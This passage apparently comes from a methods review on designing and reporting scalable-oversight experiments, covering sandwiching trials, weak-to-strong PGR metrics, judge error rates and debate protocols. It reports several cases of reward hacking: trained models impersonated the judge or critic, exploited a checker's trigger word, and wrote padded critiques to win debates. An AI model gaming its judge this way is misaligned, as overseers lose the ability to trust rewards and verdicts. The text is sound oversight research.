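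An experiment of this kind should therefore require the assisted human to beat both the unaided human and the model alone, each by a margin fixed in advance. Requiring both gives a useless protocol no extra chance to succeed, whereas a free choice between the two baselines would. Researchers must also specify in advance how they will prompt the model, since better prompting raised its score by about eight points on both tasks.

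Bowman and colleagues' participants pass if passing only means scoring higher than both baselines. All four participants on each task scored above 71% with the assistant, while the model's best scores on the two tasks were 65.6% and 66.9%. They therefore succeeded whichever baseline is used, though the choice changes how large the success was.

Recchia and colleagues preregistered comparisons of people's accuracy after a chat with GPT-3.5 against both their own earlier accuracy and the model's. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after the chat. The team chose questions so that the model, asked directly, was right on exactly three of every four, which fixed the model-only score at 75% before anyone took part. Participants improved significantly on their first answers but reached only 71%, significantly below the model (p = 0.007). If the team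 had planned only the comparison with first answers, it could have reported that chatting with the model works.

The second test is hard to pass. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human usually lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues did pass the test, by accepting the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was high and asking people when it was low. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and the combination 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. They chose the confidence cutoff from those that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly, although a range of other cutoffs also beat the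 AI. Some of the people who saw the evidence may also have had practice from earlier rounds.

Passing both tests still doesn't prove that people can catch a model's mistakes. Someone who knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses among the four options on the rest would score about 57% alone. If they instead copied the model, which is also right 57% of the time, on the questions they couldn't answer, they would score about 76%. That is almost exactly what the assisted participants achieved, and it requires no checking of the model's answers. This calculation is generous, because it assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they can't answer. Still, it shows that the MMLU result could arise without any skill at oversight. The advantage of combining answers this way also shrinks as models come to know everything their users know.

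Recchia and colleagues suspect that something like this happened. In Bowman's MMLU data, they found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. People may have done best when they used their own knowledge or took the model's word. A replication dataset had the same pattern. This is weak evidence, since a hard question could by itself produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer, and QuALITY had no such pattern. A team can test the suspicion more directly by recording each person's answer before the chat and counting how often people who didn't know the answer rejected a wrong one from the model.

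Requiring people to beat the model is also open to a reasonable objection. Deferring to a model is a good strategy when it is honest and usually right, but a terrible one when it is trying to deceive its supervisors. Half of Recchia's chat participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did no better overall than the other half and did not beat the model, but an exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. If that finding holds up, the protocol could be worth using even though it fails the double threshold. Researchers who care mainly about the questions the model gets wrong can make accuracy on them the primary outcome from the start.

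### Confident mistakes

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether people know when they are wrong. Bowman and colleagues asked for a confidence level with every answer and computed a calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy across five confidence levels. On QuALITY, the assistant reduced the error for individuals from 17 points to 7. Unaided people were underconfident, averaging 38% confidence and 49% accuracy. On MMLU, the error doubled from 6 points to 12, as confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%.

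The group votes were badly overconfident. The MMLU group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of its 100 questions and got about 16 of those 84 wrong. On QuALITY, the group reached that confidence on 89 questions and got about 11 wrong. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' votes by multiplying their probabilities, so four people who were each 80% sure of the same answer became almost certain as a group. This method assumes that the participants reached their views independently, but all four had consulted the same model.

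Bowman and colleagues publish one conversation as an example of people accepting false claims that sound confident. The participant had to answer which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. They reset the chat between questions and asked the model to judge individual styles true or false, a method others had recommended for exposing inconsistencies. The model's first answer was that democratic leadership was the most productive, but its next answer ranked "participative" leadership above both democratic and authoritarian leadership, so at least one answer was false. The participant chose democratic leadership anyway. Outside research may not help either. In Recchia and colleagues' study with web search, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after looking into it online, even when it was wrong.

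A team can limit confident mistakes by setting a failure criterion. For example, a protocol could fail if more than 5% of the answers given with maximum confidence are wrong, however much of the gap it closes. By this criterion, Bowman and colleagues' voting teams would have failed on both tasks, including the one where they closed 83% of the gap.

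## What must be fixed before a "performance gap recovered" figure means anything?

In the sandwiching trial, researchers measured the floor by testing people and took the ceiling from published estimates. In weak-to-strong training, researchers train the models that set the floor and the ceiling, so they can move either one by changing how they train its model.

When Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in December 2023, they used the small supervisor's score as the floor and the score of a large model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict whether people will prefer one answer over another.

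| Setting | Training | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, smallest supervisor and largest student (median) | Plain | about 25% |
| The same | With a confidence loss | nearly 80% |
| Chess, smallest supervisors | Plain | close to 0 |
| Chess, supervisor not much smaller than the student | Plain | above 40% at best |
| Reward modelling | Plain | about 10% |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. It greatly raised PGR for the largest students, slightly hurt the smaller ones, and had little effect or did some harm on a few datasets. Elsewhere in the paper, Burns and colleagues report that plain training of GPT-4 with a "GPT-2-level" supervisor recovered about half the gap. The confidence loss added about 30 points or about 55, depending on which starting figure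 a reader uses.

The 80% is less likely to be due to luck than most such figures. Burns and colleagues obtained it with GPT-4, which they had held out during development along with about half of the 22 language tasks, and they tuned their settings on only 8 of those tasks. Their summary of the best results is more exploratory because it uses a different method for each kind of task: the confidence loss for language, a chain of intermediate models for chess, and extra training on conversations for reward modelling. A team that wants to confirm one of these results has to name the task, the two models and the method in advance.

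### Reference points that move with the method

Before the student saw any of the supervisor's labels, Burns and colleagues trained it further on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings. This helped the student, but it also helped the ceiling model, which learned from correct labels. They rightly retrained the ceiling model with the same extra step, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points.

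Suppose the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 70%, and the extra step raises the student from 61% to 64% and the ceiling to 72%. The student has then recovered 40% of the gap if the old ceiling is used, but 33% if the new one is used. Any part of the method that doesn't depend on the supervisor's labels could also raise the ceiling, so it should be applied when measuring the ceiling too.

A poorly trained ceiling inflates PGR in the same way, and can push it above 1. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B on maths answers from Llama 3 8B. On the MATH competition problems, the small model scored 23.8%, the large model trained on correct solutions scored 33.2%, and their best student scored 35.2%, a PGR of 121%. The student may really be better than the "ceiling", since it learned only from answers that the models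 had given consistently, and the official solutions aren't necessarily the best training material. In that case, 33.2% understates what the large model could do, and the PGR of 121% is hard to interpret.

A higher floor can give a more accurate student a lower PGR, even when nobody has done anything questionable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports results for two copies of a student, one taught science questions by GPT-2 and the other by a stronger supervisor. The second copy was ten points more accurate (88.1% against 77.9%), but its PGR was slightly lower (45% against 46%) because its supervisor had set a higher floor. PGR measures how much a student improves on its supervisor, so a team that wants the best student should compare accuracies.

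With several supervisors there are also several possible floors. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), which presents a method for combining the supervisors' labels, computes a PGR against each supervisor and averages them. A team could instead use the accuracy of the best supervisor or of the combined labels as the floor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of models that beating the combined labels, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on correct labels are three different results, none of which implies another.

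### Choosing a checkpoint with the answers in hand

A model's accuracy changes during training, and researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as it does. In weak-to-strong training, the last checkpoint is often not the best. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. This could happen within the first pass through the training data.

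Burns and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint on the language tasks. Taking the best one according to the correct labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than taking the last one. It was also about 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels was best, which needs no correct labels. On reward modelling, using the correct labels raised PGR by about 5 points. They call this use of the correct labels "cheating" and don't count it as a valid method. Their language results use the weak-label rule, and they trained the chess and reward models for a fixed time.

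A student that ends training at 40% could thus rise to 55% without further training. Part of the increase would be real and part luck, which is why Burns and colleagues warn that their best scores may be slightly too high. The temptation to use correct labels would grow if AI agents were searching for methods to raise PGR.

When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with smaller open models, it split each dataset into four parts: one to train the supervisor, one for the supervisor to label as training data for the student, one with weak labels to decide when to stop training, and one with correct labels for the final test. This split is worth copying because of the number of points at stake. If a team intends to use correct labels to choose a checkpoint, it should say so in advance and report the figure as an upper bound.

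### Dividing by a small gap

PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, so a one-point error in a score matters more when that gap is small. Shi and colleagues checked this by testing some of their student models, from the DeepSeek series, on both 500 and 5,000 MATH problems.

| | 500 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 20.1% |
| Student after one stage of the method | 21.2% (PGR 120%) | 20.0% (PGR 99%) |
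| Student after two stages | 21.8% (PGR 127%) | 20.9% (PGR 107%) |

On the smaller test, the gap between floor and ceiling is 41 problems, so each additional correct answer raises PGR by 2.4 points. The students' accuracy differed by about one point between the two tests, but their PGR differed by about 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that the 500 problems are representative enough. That seems fair for accuracy, but the claim that the one-stage student closed the whole gap is true by a comfortable margin on one test and narrowly false on the other.

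Their method discards answers that a model gives too inconsistently, and the researchers have to choose the cutoffs. For Llama 3 on MATH, they report 23 versions with different settings, all scored on the same 500 problems. The PGRs range from −13% to 121%, with a median of 89%, and the headline figure is the highest of them.

Some gaps are even smaller. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one supervisor scored 11.6% on a set of school maths problems and the ceiling was 12.6%. On the standard test of 1,319 problems, that gap is about 13 answers, so each answer is worth nearly 8 points of PGR.

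With another dataset, the same supervisor scored 89.4% and the "ceiling" only 89.1%. The paper rightly calls PGR invalid in such cases and leaves the cell empty. Computing it anyway would give a PGR of 200% to a student that scored 88.8%, worse than both, because the formula would divide one negative number by another. A student that scored 90.0%, better than both, would get −200%.

A negative PGR with a proper gap is easy to interpret, because it means the student did worse than its teacher. Researchers should keep it in their results. When Shi and colleagues had models answer school maths problems without writing out their reasoning, the small model scored 14.6% and the student it taught scored 13.6%. The ceiling was 30.9%, so the PGR was −6%.

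### How uncertain is a PGR?

All three scores contain some error. If they are independent, the variance of PGR is approximately

[var(achieved) + PGR² × var(ceiling) + (1 − PGR)² × var(floor)] / gap²

where the gap is the ceiling minus the floor. The formula comes from asking how much PGR changes when each score changes a little. An error in the achieved score always counts in full. An error in the ceiling hardly matters when PGR is near 0 and matters most when it is near 1, while for the floor it is the other way round.

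Take the invented debate trial with a floor of 60%, an achieved score of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, and suppose that each rests on 400 separate judgments. The variance of a proportion p from n judgments is p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.000600 for the floor, 0.000525 for the achieved score and 0.000400 for the ceiling. PGR is 0.5, so the top of the fraction is

0.000525 + 0.25 × 0.000400 + 0.25 × 0.000600 = 0.000775

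Dividing by the squared gap, 0.04, gives 0.0194. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.14, so the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.77. The trial exactly met its success threshold of 0.5, but the data are also compatible with a PGR just above the failure criterion of 0.2.

Now suppose the scores are 70%, 72.5% and 75%. PGR is still 0.5 and the number of judgments hasn't changed, but the gap is 5 points instead of 20. The standard error rises to about 0.55 and the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6, so the team has learned almost nothing from the trial. Even that interval is optimistic, because the approximation breaks down when the denominator might be zero, and with a gap this small the measured ceiling has about a 6% chance of falling below the measured floor.

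A team can test a PGR threshold without dividing by the gap between floor and ceiling. For a threshold t, it checks whether the achieved score is at least (1 − t) × floor + t × ceiling. When t is 0.5, that is the midpoint between floor and ceiling.

The formula also needs the right variances. If all three models answer the same questions, their errors are correlated, so the team should resample the questions and recompute all three scores together. Trained models also vary from run to run, and adding test questions doesn't remove that variation. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* is unusual in reporting a spread with its PGRs, for example 0.421 ± 0.042 for a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009. But 0.042 is roughly 0.009 divided by the gap of about 0.21 between the floor and the ceiling, so the spread seems to leave out any uncertainty in either.

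### One figure from many tasks

Researchers who test a method on several tasks have to combine the results somehow. In one of their comparisons, Lang and colleagues got these scores with their own method:

| Task | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.8% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 71% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 78.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 41% |
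| CosmosQA (common-sense reading) | 79.1% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 45% |

The median PGR is 45% and the mean is 52%. The ratio of averages, which is the total points gained on all three tasks divided by the sum of the three gaps, is 51%. With a success threshold of 50%, the method fails by the median and succeeds by the other two. Lang and colleagues report the tasks separately and set no such threshold, but someone summarising their table could honestly choose any of the three.

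The mean is the riskiest choice. If the researchers add a fourth task with a gap of one point, and the student does three points worse than its supervisor on it, the PGR for that task is −300%. The mean then falls from 52% to −36%, while the median falls only to 43% and the ratio of averages to 40%. Burns and colleagues used medians for their language tasks, which protects those results from this kind of outlier.

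A median can also hide a failure. When Lang and colleagues used the confidence loss with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the PGRs on the three tasks were 61%, −11% and 27%. The median was 27%, even though the student did worse than its supervisor on one task. If that matters, the commitment needs a failure criterion for individual tasks as well as for the summary figure.

EleutherAI made several more decisions of this kind in its replication. It used 25 datasets and dropped four on which all three models were nearly perfect, which is reasonable because there was no gap to recover. It computed PGR from the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how reliably a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy. Switching from accuracy to error rate would leave PGR unchanged, but switching to a measure that stretches some parts of the scale more than others changes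 it. EleutherAI also cut off some extremely low PGRs in one of its graphs, which it disclosed in the post.

The 21 remaining datasets all had a positive PGR. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, and EleutherAI calls the evidence for it weak, since a test of the mean improvement gave p = 0.135 and a test based on ranks gave p = 0.079. A sign test, which only counts wins and ignores their size, would have given p = 0.013. A team that chose its test after seeing the results could have announced that the confidence loss works. (These models were far smaller than GPT-4, and EleutherAI points out that the original experiment had found little benefit at that size too.)

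### Was the weak supervisor worth using?

In most of these experiments the supervisor first learns from some correct labels. One could train the large model on those labels directly and skip the supervisor. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, therefore report a second measure, the outperforming ratio:

outperforming ratio = error of the large model trained directly / error of the student

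The error is the average squared distance from the true answer. A ratio below 1 means that direct training would have been better, and probably cheaper. In one of their simulations, the supervisor and the student relied on largely the same features of the data. The student had a lower error than its supervisor, so its PGR was positive, but it couldn't beat the directly trained model. Both measures could also get worse as the researchers provided more correct labels, so the plan has to specify the number of labels.

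A low ratio wouldn't show that weak supervision is useless for tasks that lack correct labels. But the ratio is easy to report next to PGR, and reporting it stops a team from recommending a method that performs worse than a simpler use of the same data.

### Debate training and two possible floors

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reported that training by debate reduces reward hacking, and its main results include a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45%. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts replace human ratings. The method's main weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors and earns more reward without getting better at the task.

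Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The trained model wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour, and Bob's was the share against. The comparison condition had no Bob, so the judge saw only the solution. In the ceiling condition, a program set the reward by comparing Alice's answer with the correct one.

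The model's best accuracy on validation problems, which it had not trained on, was 72.63% without a critic, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% for the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues use training without a critic as the floor, so debate recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between floor and ceiling, or 45%. But the original definition uses the supervisor's own score as the floor. They measured that too, by having the judge solve the problems, and it got 66.70% right. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

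| | Accuracy | PGR with training without a critic as the floor | PGR with the judge's own score as the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge solving the problems itself | 66.70% | – | 0% |
| Training without a critic | 72.63% | 0% | 56% |
| Debate | 74.74% | 45% | 76% |
| Training on correct answers | 77.30% | 100% | 100% |

Both floors make sense. The first measures what debate adds to ordinary AI feedback, and the second measures how far the trained model surpassed its judge. With a success threshold of 0.5 and a failure criterion of 0.2, debate is inconclusive under the first floor and a clear success under the second. Ordinary training without a critic also succeeds under the second, so the first is better for testing whether debate helps. Kenton and colleagues chose the first, which gives them the lower figure.

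They describe their analysis in an appendix, which lets readers see how many decisions went into the 45%:

- They picked the best checkpoint of every run by looking at accuracy on the validation problems, which requires correct answers, and took the reported accuracy from the same problems. Their rule was more cautious than taking the highest score, as it averaged over neighbouring checkpoints and used the lower end of an uncertainty range.
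- They pooled three runs without a critic, which differed only in their random seed, and four debate runs, which differed in the word limit for critiques or in the prompt. They checked that the debate runs behaved similarly before relying on this.
- They trained the ceiling once.
- They treated several answers to the same problem as independent, although a hard problem tends to produce several wrong ones. They list this as a known limitation that makes their statistics overconfident.

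The single ceiling run matters most for the ratio. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had scored one point higher, at 78.30%, and 57% if it had scored one point lower.

The published uncertainty ranges imply standard errors of about 0.5 points for each of the two training methods and 0.7 for the ceiling. Putting these into the formula above gives a 95% interval for the PGR of about 17% to 74%, which would be wider if it allowed for related answers and for variation between ceiling runs. The evidence that debate's peak was higher at all is much stronger than the evidence for the share of the gap recovered, although the 99.87% probability that Kenton and colleagues give for a higher peak is overconfident.

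They call the gain in peak accuracy small and give more importance to how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth, measured by a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy declined, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. With debate, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

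Their reason for preferring this result also bears on which checkpoints to compare. Someone who trains a model on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that still works well whenever they happen to stop. Comparing peaks gives the condition without a critic the unrealistic benefit of a perfectly timed stop. If Kenton and colleagues had committed to comparing the last checkpoints, debate would probably have looked better than it does at 45%.

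This is persuasive, but easier to rely on when a team says it beforehand. The protocol was also still changing. In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues added limits of up to 150 words, and expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restricts the players. Versions that allowed a draw, or used a critic that didn't learn, did the same as or worse than training without a critic.

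The team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, a third turn, in which Alice answered the critique, kept the verdicts more accurate. The third turn had brought no benefit with the normal judge in early tests. The right number of turns therefore seems to depend on the judge, and a confirmatory trial would have to fix both in advance. These results come from maths problems with a single correct answer, and Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion where no such answer exists.

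### What a PGR commitment has to name

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Score | The measure (such as accuracy), the test questions, and the number of answers per question |
| Models and method | The supervisor, the student and one method for each task, with the tasks and models held out during development |
| Floor | Whose score it is, and which supervisor's if there are several |
| Ceiling | How the researchers train and tune it, and which steps of the method it also gets |
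| Labels | How many correct labels the supervisor learns from, and the score of the large model trained on them directly |
| Checkpoint | A fixed point in training, or a rule that uses no correct labels |
| Runs | How many training runs each condition gets, including the ceiling, and which ones the researchers will pool |
| Several tasks | Median, mean or ratio of averages, and a failure criterion for single tasks |
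| Uncertainty | An interval that covers errors in all three scores and allows for related answers |
| Thresholds | The PGR that counts as success and the PGR that counts as failure, with a minimum gain in points |
| Minimum gap | The smallest distance between floor and ceiling at which the researchers will report a PGR at all |

A PGR figure is valid only if the gap between floor and ceiling meets a minimum, which should be set in points based on the precision of the scores. Suppose a team wants a standard error of at most 0.1 for a PGR near 0.5, so that it can tell 0.5 from 0.2. If the three scores have equal standard errors, the gap must be about twelve times that error, or 12 points for a standard error of one point. The team can measure the floor and ceiling and drop tasks with too small a gap before it trains any student, when it can't yet know which tasks would help its result.

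Kenton and colleagues' scores were more precise than that, so the same rule would have required a gap of about 7 points, but their gap was 4.7. A team with this rule in its plan would have reported the three accuracies and a gain of 2.1 points, without the percentage.

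## Which judge errors should be limited when someone argues for the wrong answer?

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Accuracy, and any PGR computed from it, counts both errors equally, so when most answers are right, a judge who never rejects a wrong answer can still score well.

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and a judge accepts them all. The judge is 90% accurate, but the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) is 100%. The false rejection rate (the share of right answers the judge rejects) is 0%. The table compares this judge with two other invented judges who do some checking.

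| Judge | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 90.0% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lenient | 10 | 55 | 93.5% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Careful | 100 | 20 | 88.0% | 0.75 | 0.54 |

By accuracy, the careful judge is the worst of the three.

Researchers often use macro-F1 or the Matthews correlation coefficient to avoid this problem. The F1 score for right answers is 2A / (2A + E), where A is the number of right answers the judge accepts and E is the number of mistakes of both kinds. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2R / (2R + E), where R is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the 100 wrong answers count as much as the 900 right ones. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

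(A × R − false acceptances × false rejections) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all right × all wrong)

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. (For a judge who accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to call the result 0.)

The judge who accepts everything scores badly on both measures, but the lenient judge scores better than the careful one on both despite accepting nearly three times as many wrong answers. Each measure combines the two kinds of error in one number, so a judge can make up for accepting wrong answers by rejecting fewer right ones. Both measures also depend on the share of answers that are right. If only half of the 1,000 answers were right and the two error rates stayed the same, the careful judge's macro-F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.84.

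The false acceptance rate is also insufficient on its own. A judge who rejects everything has a perfect rate of 0%, and the rate doesn't measure what share of the accepted answers are wrong. For the careful judge, that share is 20 of 820 (2%) when 90% of the answers are right, but 100 of about 544 (18%) when half are. A team that makes the false acceptance rate its primary outcome should therefore also cap the false rejection rate and fix the share of wrong answers in the test.

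### When verdicts become rewards

If developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model, a false rejection denies the model a reward for a correct answer, while a false acceptance rewards it for a wrong one. The evidence that false acceptances are worse depends on whether the model can learn to cause them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which a model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

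J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is 0 and gets worse if J is negative. The judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a J of 0, so their verdicts give no training signal. The careful judge has a higher J than the lenient one (0.69 against 0.44), although the lenient judge ranks higher on the other three measures.

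An extra point of false acceptance lowers J by as much as an extra point of false rejection, so this theory gives no reason to treat them differently. Experiments with random errors have had mixed results. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the trained model in Rad and colleagues' coding experiments scored 20.8 without errors. At a J of 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a similar test with many combinations of error rates. The best reward was 0.896 with 50% false rejections and 5% false acceptances, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. The order reversed at 30% and 5%, where the best reward was 0.900 with more false rejections and 0.905 with more false acceptances. Nearly all of these results come from a single run per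 setting, and the paper concludes that they don't establish a general preference for either kind of error.

Limiting false acceptances matters much more when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, while false acceptances that a model can trigger can stall learning or make it collapse. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a model also found what the judge would accept, producing solutions that impersonated the judge.

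Models adapt to false rejections too, but less harmfully. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

These error rates also change as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. They recommend measuring both error rates on answers from the model being trained, at both the start and end of training. A team that measures false acceptances only on the untrained model's mistakes may be testing the judge on mistakes that are easier to catch than those it will see later.

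### Five pairings of debater and judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) measured judge errors in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. The other two worked on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

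The debater model played two roles. As proposer it wrote a solution, and as critic it said whether it agreed with that solution. The two then argued for two rounds, and the judge accepted or rejected the solution. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer defended its own solution. Neither condition required the model to defend an answer it disagreed with.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error counts. They are approximate because the question sets differed slightly between conditions.

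| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy, then debate | Critic's lead over a judge who sees only the answer, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 61%, 33% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 49%, 22% | 16 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 70%, 47% | 12 |
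| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 42%, 42% | −6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 38%, 43% | 1 |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two, where the experiment could have reliably detected a gain of about 3 to 5 points. Elasky and colleagues report that in the three successful pairings, debate cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, false acceptances fell by 23 to 28 points, but the judges still accepted between 22% and 47% of the wrong answers they saw. If the team had set a 10% limit on the share of wrong answers accepted, debate would have failed in all five pairings.

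Debate raised Opus 4.5's false acceptances from 16.0% to 18.5% of verdicts, compared with showing it only the proposed answer. Macro-F1 still rose from about 0.62 to 0.77, because false rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 0.8%. A team that mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers could reasonably count this result as a failure.

### A condition found in the same data

To explain the three successes and two failures, Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This means the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

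The table's last column fits the first part. To test the second part, they had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of the verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% without a critic but in 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate dropped from 61–67% to 25–53%. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The gpt-oss judge invented a line of code that handled this case and accepted the program with 99% confidence. No person checked Claude's ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drops are large.

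They also reran the judging in the first pairing with a stronger judge, the 122B model itself. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With a simpler prompt as well, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. Debate's macro-F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while the consultancy judge improved. This fits the condition, since the critic has less to add when the judge is already good.

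In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. Copying would have worked because the critics were trying to be right, but it would give no protection against a critic who lied.

With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis. They found it in the same results that it explains, and its two parts always held or failed together, so nobody knows whether both are necessary. A new experiment could register this prediction:

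On a separate sample with known answers, the team measures the critic's lead over the answer-only judge and how often the judge does its own checking when a critic is present. If the lead is at least 10 points and the judge checks in at least 75% of verdicts, the team predicts that debate will lower the false acceptance rate by at least 10 points compared with consultancy. If either threshold is missed, the team predicts that debate will lower it by less than 5 points.

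The cutoffs are invented, but they fall between the two groups in the table. The experiment should include pairings where only one part holds, such as a strong critic with a judge who doesn't check. A large gain in one of those pairings, or no gain where both parts hold, would count against the hypothesis.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows why the answer key needs a validity condition. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. The team later blamed the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, such as a test that required a list of 9 dates where the instructions implied 10. A judge may be right to accept a program that such a key marks wrong. The examples make this explanation plausible, but the team found it only after a bad result. An audit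 before the trial would avoid the suspicion that the team was explaining the result away.

### Overseers who expect the model to be right

In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, people reached 71% accuracy and the model 75%. The people's average hides how much worse they did when the model's initial answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one such question, and 72 got it right. The other 120, or about 62%, did not, which approximates a false acceptance rate. On the questions where the model was right, people's accuracy was about 82%.

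Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together useful information in 40 of them, or 21% of the 192 cases.

The researchers had predicted that people would move less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. They did, but they still moved towards it. For someone who started at 50%, the average shift would have raised confidence in the model's answer to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

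The participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. In their second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident even in the wrong ones, despite a bonus of $15 for each correct answer. Someone who expects the model to be right may find one true statement in its argument and take that as support for the conclusion.

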